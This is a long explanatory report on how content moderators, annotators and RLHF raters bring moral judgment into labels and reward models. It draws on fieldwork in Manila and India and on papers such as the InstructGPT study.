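# How data annotators and raters interpret morality at work: the evidence from fieldwork

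## How human judgments become labels, and what fieldwork can observe

Data workers sort, label and compare material for technology companies. Some are content moderators, who decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. Annotators attach labels to text, images or other data so that engineers can train or test a model. Raters score or compare a system's outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot. Technology companies buy much of this work through vendors, the firms that supply the workers. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute for Germany's development agency, GIZ, finds that workers in countries such as India, the Philippines and Kenya dominate the lower-paid end of the market.

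The client also writes guidelines, the instructions on how to label, rate or moderate. The guidelines do not settle every case, so workers sometimes have to decide what counts as cruel, indecent or harmful. This is moral interpretation, the use of one's own sense of right, wrong, harm or decency to decide what a guideline means in a given case. Researchers who study data work want to know when that sense affects the label, when somebody overrules it, and whose values the finished data therefore reflect.

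### Three kinds of work

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. The caption said the user wanted to reclaim the words. Meta, which owns Instagram, bans slurs but lets people use them about themselves in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them. Five moderators reviewed the post. The first took no action, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. All five spoke fluent Arabic, though Meta gave them their guidance in English. *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes these reviews and finds the removal a clear error. The moderators did not all face quite the same question, since the earliest report complained of nudity and only a later one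 of hate speech. But judging the post under the slur policy meant deciding whether the user's stated purpose outweighed the presence of words on Meta's list, and fluent Arabic speakers disagreed about the result.

A safety filter is a model that sorts text into permitted and unwanted kinds, and it learns from examples that people have labelled. OpenAI built a filter of this kind into ChatGPT using labels from outsourced workers in Kenya, according to TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list OpenAI's categories as sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories by severity. They give "I will kill you" as an example of violence, but concede that it might be unobjectionable in fiction. A worker who finds that sentence in a short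 story must choose between a subcategory for threats, which the filter should catch, and one for neutral depictions of violence in context, which it should let through.

Raters have even more room for judgment when they choose the better of two chatbot answers. Suppose a user writes that a cousin who never repaid an earlier loan has asked for another. Answer A advises her to refuse and protect her savings. Answer B advises her to lend what she can spare, because family comes first. Both are polite and neither contains a false statement. The rater's choice becomes a preference label, a record that a rater judged one output better than another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the guidelines that OpenAI gave its raters for evaluating InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In borderline cases, raters were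 to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and ultimately to "use your best judgment".

### From client to dataset

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into designing the task, managing annotators while they label, assessing quality, and then improving or adjudicating the results. When the work is outsourced, several companies share these stages, and a moral interpretation can be introduced or removed at nearly every handover.

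Clients make the first moral judgments, before workers see any data. One of OpenAI's subcategories covered sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, and Markov and colleagues note that it followed United States law most closely. A worker in another country who applied it correctly would be applying American standards. Clients also rank values against each other. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions could have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders without any change in their own beliefs.

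The wording of the guidelines determines how much workers must decide for themselves. At OpenAI, imprecise instructions left annotators to rely on their own judgment, and their labels were inconsistent. Markov and colleagues responded by holding regular calibration sessions to review edge cases and disagreements between outside annotators and internal auditors, and then rewrote the instructions. Most corrections go from client to worker, but through this process a worker's reading of the teenager's story could in principle become part of the instructions.

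The vendor, or the client acting as its own recruiter, then selects the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and they asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. They also tested whether candidates flagged the same passages as sensitive as they did, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Candidates whose sense of what is offensive differed greatly from OpenAI's were therefore unlikely to be hired, so their disagreement doesn't appear in the labels.

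Workers at a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, an office-based vendor, also answer to team leaders, quality auditors and client-facing supervisors, any of whom can set a house rule. The workers GIZ cites report having seconds per item and accuracy targets of 98% to 99%, with extra hours or dismissal for those who miss them. Such targets give workers a reason to choose the label the auditor will probably choose, whatever they think of the passage themselves. Deference can have the same effect even without a target. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting who labels a dataset, notes that workers often assume the client knows better because the client supplied both the data and the categories.

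Labels can also differ for reasons other than moral disagreement, such as the design of the task. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task. Depending on the design, people marked 52% to 59% of items as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech.

Quality checks mostly rely on agreement scores, which measure how often workers give the same label as each other or as a reference answer. The raw percentage overstates how consistent workers are when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose two workers each flag 10% of passages as violent and agree on 90% of all passages. They both flagged only a third of the passages that either flagged. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common score that sets chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1,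 is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) for this pair, or about 0.44.

A reference answer, or gold label, is one that an expert or the client has fixed beforehand. Markov and colleagues treated their auditors' labels as the truth and scored annotators against them. If the auditor thinks the threat in the story is harmless, the worker who flagged it counts as wrong. Whether the auditor's judgment deserves that authority is a philosophical question that scoring can't settle. High agreement among raters can't settle it either, because it can hide a bias they all share, as Zhao (2026) warns in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*.

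Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. A worker may have missed that the passage was a story, which Harvey and colleagues would class as error. The guidelines may not mention fiction (ambiguity), or the passage may have been cut too short for anyone to tell (impossibility). Or two careful people may disagree about whether a death threat in a teenager's story does any harm (subjectivity). The agreement score does not distinguish between these four causes. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. It would help to give the same worker the same item again some weeks later, because workers should repeat a judgment they hold with conviction but usually not a slip. Harvey and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported running this simple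 test.

The last step is to decide what goes into the dataset. Teams that collect several labels per item often keep the majority's. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. This meant that the rater couldn't be outvoted, but also that nobody could see whether another rater would have chosen differently.

### From preference labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that human raters preferred. For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine outputs make 36) and used them to train a reward model, which predicts which output raters would prefer. Finally, the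 language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model assigns each answer one number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability.

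Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about the cousin's loan. Seventy of them choose A, the refusal, 90% of the time, and the other thirty choose it 20% of the time. If everyone contributes the same number of comparisons, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the score gap is ln(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.80 in favour of A. A reward model for the seventy alone would have a gap of about 2.20, while one for the thirty alone would have a gap of about −1.39, in favour of B. The pooled score doesn't show this disagreement, because 100 raters who each chose A 69% of the time would have produced the same 0.80.

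*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the separate groups, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this loss of information to the assumption that raters are interchangeable, under which conflict between them is noise around a shared truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, has the same problem.

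Training can then enlarge the majority's lead. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β is how strongly training shifts the model. If the original model gave only answers A and B, equally often, the trained model would advise refusing the loan 69% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 5. Many developers also take a majority vote before fitting scores, which in this example would turn 69% into 100% at the outset.

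Developers can train models with written principles as well as human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, as Zhao describes it, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, so people exercise their judgment when they write the principles. But companies still buy comparisons from people. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, quotes Anthropic's statement that, for its Claude 3 models, outside platforms manage workers whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs. The survey finds a similar statement for Claude 4.

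### What each kind of fieldwork can show

Company records are weak evidence of how a worker reasoned. When the Oversight Board asked Meta why its moderators had got the Arabic post wrong, Meta declined to speculate, because its reviewers do not write down their reasons. Researchers who want those reasons have to go to the workers, and what they learn depends a good deal on the method they use.

In participant observation, a researcher spends time in the workplace and sometimes does the job. A researcher sitting beside the moderator who restored the post could see whether the moderator read the caption, hesitated, or asked a team leader, and might overhear the rule of thumb that settled the decision. No other method lets researchers observe an interpretation as it happens. However, they usually need the vendor's permission, and people may follow the rules more closely when a visitor is present.

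An interviewer who met a moderator six months after they approved a post would hear an account of why it had seemed acceptable, which might mention family history or a religious upbringing. Interviews reveal beliefs that never show in behaviour, including a moderator's private disagreement with a decision made under orders. But people tidy up their reasons afterwards, and the interviewer can seldom check the account against the original post.

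Documentary film records workers' voices and faces, and sometimes their surroundings, so viewers can judge how sure a worker sounds. But the director chooses who speaks and edits what they say, and may restage the work because no client would allow filming of the real task queue. Journalists are better placed to get contracts, payslips and internal messages and to ask the company to respond to them. But they understandably look for harm, and rarely report small, routine judgments. Worker testimony, which workers write or record on their own account, draws on years at the job and uses shorthand that an outsider would miss. But it comes from one position, often that of someone with a grievance. Nondisclosure agreements, which forbid workers to reveal details of the job, limit all three kinds of source.

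The stronger studies combine methods. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined 210 instruction documents from data work in Latin America, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, and carried out participant observation. The documents and interviews let them compare what clients had asked for with what workers believed they were doing. They concluded that the instructions reflected the clients' worldviews and that economic dependence led workers to obey the instructions.

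### Views, labels and models

Three claims are easy to confuse in this literature: that workers hold moral views formed where they live, that these views change the labels, and that the changed labels alter a model. Each needs its own evidence, and fieldwork is much better at providing some of it than the rest.

Interviews can establish what annotators think. If a moderator says that she finds a picture shameful and that her client evidently does not, there is little reason to doubt her. But her statement doesn't establish whether she labels the picture as shameful, because the screening, the house rules and the auditor can also influence her label. The obedient workers Miceli and Posada describe may have had strong opinions that were never recorded in a dataset.

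Showing that views change labels requires different people to label the same items under the same instructions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. In their statistical model, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within each group also differed considerably. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

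In the same study, Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on ratings from different groups, and the copies differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. When raters disagreed, keeping every rating cut toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. These results are good evidence that the choice of raters can alter a model, but weaker evidence that it does so in commercial work, because the raters were online participants giving their own opinions, with no vendor, accuracy target or auditor to satisfy.

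By contrast, the InstructGPT data suggest that replacing a fifth of the raters would have changed little, but the data contain few moral questions. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. However, these raters had passed a screening for agreement with the researchers. The contractors also tagged only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgment, so even a deep moral division among the raters would hardly have changed these percentages.

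## Content moderators in Manila

Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent eight years interviewing content moderators. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) includes a chapter on Manila. *The Cleaners* (2018), a documentary that she advised, introduced other Manila moderators to a much wider audience. Some of them described the job in religious terms, and a few writers have since suggested, on thin evidence, that Catholic morality influences what is removed from social media.

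### Five moderators at Eastwood City

Roberts met five moderators at Eastwood City, an office and shopping district in Metro Manila. They talked in a coffee shop near a monument to outsourcing workers, according to Jacobin's *The Internet’s Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019). Filipinos in her study often turned to moderation when they couldn't get a more competitive call-centre job. Still, *Digital Refuse* (Roberts, 2016) describes business process outsourcing work at its best as a good professional job, with relatively high pay and an air-conditioned office, so these workers had reason to want to keep their jobs.

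Akgul, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, reports that the five worked through profiles for a dating app with millions of users around the world. One of them, whom Roberts calls Drake Pineda, had a quota of about 150 items an hour. A colleague remembered when it was 100, which means the average time for each item had fallen from 36 seconds to 24. The workers partly blamed cheaper competition from India, and their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24.

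Reports of the pace elsewhere in Manila vary widely. The South China Morning Post's *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter* (2019) puts it at several hundred decisions a day. Paris LA's *The Cleaners*, a notice of the film, reports a target of 25,000 images a day for each moderator, which would allow little more than a second per image. But the Inquirer's *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* (2018) gives 25,000 as the number of items that Filipino moderators delete between them. In Pineda's 24 seconds, a moderator could feel disgust at a photograph but could hardly work out whether an unfamiliar joke from another country is cruel.

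Unfamiliar jokes were a large part of the difficulty of moderating content in Manila. Roberts (2016) explains in *Commercial Content Moderation* that moderators have to judge what an imagined audience, often in a country they don't live in, would accept, and that this may differ from what their own moral codes would tell them. She compares this to call-centre workers taking on the culture of customers abroad. Moderators also have to learn another society's racist and misogynist tropes before they can recognise them. Manila was an extreme case. The South China Morning Post reported that moderators there received posts from everywhere, in up to ten languages they did not speak, while those in India and the United States mostly screened posts from their own countries.

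A moderator may judge content by what she expects to offend users rather than by what offends her. For example, a moderator in Manila might approve a swimsuit photograph on a dating profile, even if she thinks it indecent, because she knows the app's users expect such pictures. If she then misses an American racial slur, she may never have heard it. An analyst who saw only these two decisions might conclude that she was relaxed about both sex and racism, and could be wrong about both.

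### Company rules and a moderator's conscience

Roberts also makes the stronger claim that the rules of employers and platforms override the moral codes of individual moderators. One of her interviewees, a longtime moderator who had become a manager, said that the work meant putting aside personal beliefs and morality.

Her clearest example comes from a Silicon Valley company she calls MegaTech. Max Breen, a white moderator aged 24, objected to videos featuring blackface, the practice of darkening one's skin to caricature Black people. MegaTech's confidential policy did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. Moderators could send doubtful videos to SecPol, a policy team of four or five people, and discuss them at a weekly meeting. They could ask why a video was allowed and point out videos that broke no specific rule but that they thought should come down.

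Breen used these meetings to argue against the blackface rule and had, by his own count, "probably ten meltdowns" about it. SecPol always let him speak but never agreed with him or changed the policy, so he and his colleagues had to leave such videos up.

This case is unusually informative because Roberts recorded both the rule and the worker's opinion of it. A model trained on MegaTech's decisions would have learned the company's view that blackface was usually acceptable, with no trace of Breen's objections. Roberts thinks commercial interest did much to shape the company's values, since a platform that seems too restrictive may lose users and therefore advertising. In a passage quoted in getAbstract's summary of her book, she also traces MegaTech's policies to the educated, wealthy, libertarian and racially uniform setting of Silicon Valley. During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings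 that began in late 2010, Breen had to review a lot of violent footage, and Akgul reports that decisions about whether to show it usually had to do with American foreign policy at the time.

"Supersede" fairly describes who had the final say, but it may be too strong for some decisions. A specific rule covered blackface, so Breen had little to interpret. When no rule fitted, a moderator who felt something was wrong could at least start a discussion with SecPol.

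Roberts also suspects that a moderator's sympathy sometimes decided the outcome. Hillary Adams, a young woman from Texas, posted a YouTube video of her father, a family court judge, beating her when she was a teenager. The video seemed to break YouTube's rules on violence against children, yet it stayed up after millions of people had seen it. Roberts infers that someone on the moderation team must have sided with Adams. That is possible, but a policy manager could equally have made an exception because the video exposed abuse, and Roberts has no account from whoever made the decision.

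Moderators in Manila had less opportunity to argue than Breen did. In Roberts's account, distance and layers of contractors usually prevent outsourced workers from taking a complaint to the platform. *Ignored and Deleted* (Baek 2022), a thesis on Filipino moderators, describes two scenes from *The Cleaners* that show the effect. After seeing sexual abuse of children, one moderator told a team leader that they could not go on, and the leader replied that it was their job and that they had signed a contract. Another moderator had to watch a live broadcast by a person attempting self-harm. He had to wait, because under the rule he could not shut the stream down unless the person died by suicide, even if he thought decency required him to intervene sooner.

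### Moral accounts in *The Cleaners*

Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, the German directors of *The Cleaners*, told Fortmann that they learned about the Philippines from Roberts (*In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World*). After a long search for the companies and for workers willing to talk, they filmed interviews with five Filipino moderators.

One moderator is a devout Catholic who sees her job as a battle against sin, according to the review site Make the Switch. She deleted nudity and pornography all day and dreamed about it at night. She also had to learn what she was looking at, since she had at first mistaken one sexual object for a sink plug. The Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* (2018) describes a woman, apparently the same one, who was raised deeply religious but was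 increasingly drawn to the explicit material she was screening. If she is the same woman, her religious background can't be treated as a fixed influence on her decisions, because the job was changing how she responded to the images. She may have judged them differently after a year than in her first week.

Another moderator supported Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, whose war on drugs killed thousands of people. He told the filmmakers that he was doing in his job what Duterte was doing to make the country safe. He also compared himself to a sniper, "targeting users who are breaking rules of the application" (quoted in the Inquirer). By that description, he chose his targets by the application's rules. Duterte's campaign explains why he is proud to enforce those rules, but it doesn't show that he reads them differently from a colleague who dislikes Duterte.

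His politics could have mattered in one scene, where the film shows him at work looking through photographs of people killed in drug-related violence and extrajudicial killings. A moderator could treat such a picture as gore, or as evidence of a crime that the public should see. Someone who approves of the campaign might be quicker to call it gore, but we could only tell whether he was by comparing his decisions with those of moderators who hold different political views.

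The remaining accounts are less dramatic. One moderator told the filmmakers that somebody had to guard the platform, just as in the real world. A woman recalled that her parents had urged her to study so that she would not end up cleaning other people's garbage. Now her job was to make people around the world feel safe online, she said, "but your job is not safe for you". She describes a sacrifice, though she doesn't use that word in the remarks the Inquirer quotes. Roberts's interviewees similarly said they did the work so that others would not have to see what they saw.

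### Shared values as a sales claim

While researching the film, Block and Riesewieck found a promotional video in which a vendor claimed that the Philippines had values similar to the West's. Block told Fortmann that the vendor attributed this to 300 years of Spanish rule and another hundred of American rule. (American rule lasted less than fifty years, from 1898 to 1946.) Filipinos supposedly knew the client's sports, food and, as Riesewieck put it, moral limits.

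Other vendors make much the same pitch. Baek quotes the website of MicroSourcing, a Manila firm, which described the Philippines as a "former US colony with a 90% Christian population" and a westernised culture. Another MicroSourcing page, *The Right People For Your Business Are in the Philippines*, lists "a similar outlook" among the country's advantages and warns that cultural gaps can lead to misunderstandings. The company also supplies accountants and call-centre agents, so much of this is general advertising for outsourcing. SuperStaff's *The Emotional Toll No One Talks About* applies the idea to moderation and promises that shared humour, slang and cultural nuance will lead to "better contextual decisions and higher accuracy". Piton-Global calls this cultural affinity "innate", which seems inconsistent with the usual explanation that colonial rule produced it.

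The sales claim is that Filipinos are familiar with American culture, and therefore know what Americans find offensive and agree with them about it. Roberts accepts part of this. In an interview excerpted in *The soft underbelly of social media*, she says that Filipinos' long relationship with the United States makes them better at understanding the American context, and that American companies send work to the Philippines for this reason. But understanding Americans doesn't require agreeing with them, since a Filipino moderator could know exactly what an American audience will tolerate and still think the audience depraved.

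The directors reject the claim about moral limits. Riesewieck told Fortmann that it was "simply not true", and Block said the opposite was true. Block pointed out that most Filipinos grow up as devout Catholics. He mentioned Bible verses on T-shirts, psalms on local Facebook pages and the few believers who have themselves nailed to crosses at Easter. He said suffering and sacrifice matter far more in their religion than they do in the West. These visitor's impressions make it implausible that Filipinos and Americans agree about everything, but they don't establish where a moderator in Manila would draw the line on a particular picture.

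A better objection is that "Western values" vary too much to serve as a standard. The directors noticed this when they showed the film in the United States. It includes a far-right street activist who was plainly ready to rant against minorities, but the American audience found it natural that he should be heard. The directors said Germans were much more sensitive to hate speech. A moderator with perfectly American instincts would therefore misjudge some posts for a German audience.

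Instinct is also a poor guide to finer distinctions. Nicole Wong, who helped write content rules at Google and Twitter, explains in the film why she would allow a photograph of Saddam Hussein's hanging but not footage of his body being desecrated afterwards. There may be good reasons for this distinction, but nobody could work it out from being Christian or growing up with American television. A moderator would have to learn it from the guidelines or a trainer.

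*A Nation on the Line* (Padios, 2018), an ethnography of Philippine call centres, also gives reason for doubt. It calls the supposed affinity "Filipino/American relatability" and devotes a chapter to call-centre training and the limits of this relatability. Yet the sales claim has spread well beyond the vendors. *Digitale Drecksarbeit*, a German article about the film, says that moderators must share Western moral ideas and that the Philippines can supply such staff, partly because most of the population is fervently Catholic. The film's directors reject a similar argument. Employers have also used culture to explain failures. When Indian moderators removed bikini photographs that were permitted, employers blamed the moderators' background, an explanation that an article for the Council on Foreign Relations disputes.

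### Where the language of sacrifice comes from

Block told Fortmann that many moderators need a story about sacrifice for the salvation of the world, because they couldn't otherwise bear the job. Research on Filipino Catholicism makes this claim somewhat plausible.

A moderator who talks about sacrifice may be expressing personal faith, but may also be using a stock phrase for hard work done on behalf of others. In *Export-Quality Martyrs* (2015), Bautista studied Catholic men from the province of Pampanga who whip themselves on Good Friday and who have worked abroad or have relatives who do. Politicians had been praising overseas workers in religious language for decades. In 1988, President Corazon Aquino told Filipinos working in Hong Kong that the nation was grateful for their sacrifices and called them *bagong bayani* (modern-day heroes). Catholic bishops described overseas workers as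 missionaries. Roberts borrowed the phrase "modern heroes" for the title of her Manila chapter.

Sencho, a technician whom Bautista interviewed, began whipping himself to ask for God's help while his mother worked as a domestic servant in Hong Kong to pay off a family debt. Men like him describe the ritual with the word *darame*, a kind of empathy that connects their pain with Christ's and with the suffering of someone they hope to help, often a sick relative. Moderators think in a similar way when they look at terrible things so that strangers don't have to. The resemblance is loose, because Sencho suffered for his mother and appealed to God, while a moderator protects users she will never meet and the reputation of a company that may not employ her directly.

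Sencho later worked in the Middle East himself. His training before departure taught him to bow his head when an employer was unfair, and to think of his family. If moderators have absorbed similar lessons, a religious culture that values humility and endurance might, contrary to what people usually imagine, make them more likely to apply rules they dislike, and so less likely to replace the client's morality with their own.

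Bautista's interviews also complicate any simple account of obedience. Sencho credited his strength to years of flagellation rather than to the training. Miguel, a labourer in Saudi Arabia, obeyed his employer without agreeing, as Breen did at MegaTech. His manner was just short of confrontational, and he drew confidence from having endured a ritual that he doubted his employers could. Bautista claims only an "elective affinity" between religious ideas of sacrifice and the way these men face overseas work, meaning that the two suit and reinforce each other. He explicitly declines to say that one directly causes the other.

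None of the men he describes was a moderator, and some Filipinos took office jobs at home to avoid the sacrifices that overseas workers make. Padios, who did her research between 2008 and 2013, describes her cousin Jocelyn, a nursing graduate whose family expected her to follow her aunts to the United States and send money home. Jocelyn left home and took a job answering night-time calls for an American cable company. She earned 15,000 pesos a month, more than friends in accounting or architecture, and shared a flat with three other women. Padios found that industry leaders, officials and workers saw call centres as proof that the Philippines could compete in the world economy. By the end of 2015 the industry employed 1.1 million people, and its supporters promoted it as an alternative to the country's dependence on overseas workers. A moderator in the same office district might see herself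 as a professional with a decent salary, as a martyr, or as one or the other depending on how her night went.

In *Circuits of Care*, Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos (2021) interpret moderation as the latest form of a long American dependence on Filipino care workers, and argue that moderators are asking for recognition of care that users never see. Their reading fits the woman who makes others feel safe to her own detriment. It helps explain what she thinks she is owed, but not how she would judge a borderline post.

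### From "sin" to "delete"

The film offers little support for the conclusion that Catholic morality determines what the devout moderator removes. Paris LA suggests a connection by mentioning the moderators' adherence to concepts such as sin right after noting that the Philippines is 90% Christian. But Cabana, in *Film Review* (2018), written for the *Philippine Reporter*, complains that the film has a "weird blind spot" about religion, because a moderator defines her job as eliminating sin and the film doesn't explore the remark. Viewers don't learn whether she would delete something sinful that the guidelines allowed. Cabana adds that the offices in the film are not the moderators' real workplace, so the scenes at the screens don't show how she handled her actual queue.

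The film also features only five Filipino moderators, all willing to risk being interviewed, and its directors had their own theory about Catholic sacrifice. Roberts's five interviews in Manila add some depth but are not very independent of the film, because she advised the directors and pointed them towards the city. Neither project compared Catholics with other moderators judging the same posts.

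The available comparisons suggest that religious language is a poor guide. Such language isn't peculiar to Manila. Roberts titled a chapter on North American moderators "I call myself a sin-eater", after the folk figure who takes on the sins of the dead. Another American she interviewed, Melinda Graham, was an atheist who moderated comments on a news site and, as Akgul recounts, had to hide her identity from hostile users. Breen objected to his company's rules more fiercely than any of the Filipinos in these sources, and didn't mention religion when he did.

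Pornography is a particularly bad test of whether moderators' own morality affects what they delete, because faith and company policy often forbid the same content. In 2016 a moderator took down a painting of a naked Donald Trump by the artist Illma Gore. A Catholic might have removed it because it was offensive, but an atheist applying a ban on nudity might have removed it too. Breslow argues that sexual content is hard to define, since what one person considers mundane expression is pornography to another, and points out that moderation has people from a former colony regulate their former colonisers' sexuality. Culture could therefore influence deletions, but to detect this, a researcher would need cases in which the moderator's morality and the rule call for different decisions.

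Having a moral reason to do the job is also different from interpreting a rule morally. The devout moderator could believe that God wants her to remove pornography and still define pornography exactly as her client does. Her faith would then explain why she puts up with the work, but a colleague without any faith would produce the same labels. A moderator who is only there for the salary might decide what "indecent" means from a Catholic childhood without ever mentioning sin to an interviewer. Religion may also come in only after the decision. Lester, a former moderator who had worked on YouTube and Twitter, told the South China Morning Post that he prayed every week for the images to be erased from his mind, which is evidence of how the work affected him but not of what he deleted.

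Moderators in Manila may well have used their own moral judgment to interpret some rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that supervisors told moderators not to overthink their decisions and evaluated only a small percentage of those decisions. People who have to decide within seconds probably rely on habit and gut feeling, and supervisors could not correct decisions they never checked.

Photographs of a Good Friday procession would be a good test of how moderators' backgrounds affect their labels. A moderator from Pampanga would recognise a man with a bleeding back as a penitent, while one from elsewhere might see torture. The first moderator's background might help her label the picture more accurately if the guidelines banned graphic violence but allowed religious rituals, but she might be tempted to make an exception if they banned all images of open wounds.

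A larger test would give devout and non-religious moderators the same posts, guidelines and quota. Suppose the devout group wrongly removed 9% of permitted swimsuit photographs and the other group 4%, while both wrongly removed 3% of permitted photographs of street protests. This would suggest that religious ideas of decency were affecting the labels, since haste or general strictness should have raised the devout group's errors on both kinds of photograph. If the two groups made the same errors throughout, the talk of sin would look more like a way of coping with the job. Neither Roberts's research nor *The Cleaners* included such a comparison.

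## Content moderators in India

Research in India came closer to recording moderators' real decisions than Roberts or *The Cleaners* did in Manila, where neither recorded one. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators about how they decide, and watched at least two of them work over a shared screen. Some of the 16 worked for Indian platforms. The moderators between them handled posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, according to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland release about the research.

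### Making sense of a post

Chatterjee and colleagues analyse these decisions as sensemaking, an idea from organisation studies usually associated with Karl Weick. A person in a confusing situation picks out a few cues, fits them into an explanation that seems plausible, and acts on it. If nothing goes wrong, she keeps the explanation for next time. Because the explanation only has to be good enough to act on, two careful people can explain the same situation differently.

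Suppose a profile from Manchester reads "Ageing queer, good cook, terrible dancer", and the platform's software has highlighted the second word. The moderator, in Hyderabad, has more than one policy to think about. The hate speech policy bans the word as a slur but lets people use it about themselves. The impersonation policy covers fake profiles, and a bully could have made this one to humiliate a colleague. If it is a fake, she is supposed to de-rank it, which means making it harder to find without removing it. She has never been to England and doesn't know whether a man of sixty there would call himself queer. (Some would, and others still hear the word as an insult.)

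Chatterjee and colleagues identify four mental processes that influence the final judgment, and all four would apply to this moderator. Through pattern identification, she would recall how often she has seen the word in abusive messages. Her subjective perceptions would include her feelings about the word and about gay men. She would use shared knowledge to consider her colleagues' view of similar profiles, and process optimization to judge which action is quickest. Moral interpretation belongs mostly to subjective perceptions, and habit, colleagues' advice and time pressure may lead her to a different decision.

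If a moderator deletes a word and no auditor objects, she will probably delete it again. Chatterjee and colleagues find that experienced moderators apply their earlier interpretations to later posts, and that plausibility drives their decisions more than consistency does. So a worker who gives the same item the same label twice may be repeating a guess from her first month that nobody corrected, rather than showing conviction.

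### Nineteen seconds

Moderators in the study routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland. That allows about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks. *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (Reuters, 2019) reports that Facebook moderators in Hyderabad had a load of 2,000 posts on a busy day, which allows about 14 seconds each over eight hours. Those moderators said they often took work home on their laptops to keep up, which gave some of them more time per post.

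A moderator who averages 19 seconds per item could still think carefully about some of them. If she dealt with 1,400 easy items in 15 seconds each, she would have 78 seconds for each of the other hundred. But her accuracy targets give her little reason to divide her time this way. Chatterjee's moderators had to be at least 95% accurate, which allows 75 errors in 1,500 decisions. If 75 of the items were truly unclear, a moderator could get every one of them wrong and still meet the target, provided she made no mistakes on the rest. The Hyderabad moderators had a target of 98%, which would allow only 30 errors in 1,500. With the same 75 unclear items, a moderator would need to match the auditor on at least 45 of them, even if she made no mistakes on the rest.

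*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) describes what the researchers saw on the shared screens. A 28-year-old audio moderator at an Indian platform said she would never recommend de-ranking because it took too long. De-ranking involved four steps, while ending a live stream or removing a post involved two. She skipped the items the system had flagged for de-ranking, and impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such content altogether, again because removal took two steps. A fake Manchester profile could therefore stay fully visible or be removed depending on which shortcut the moderator preferred, and the record would not show what she thought about impersonation in either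 case.

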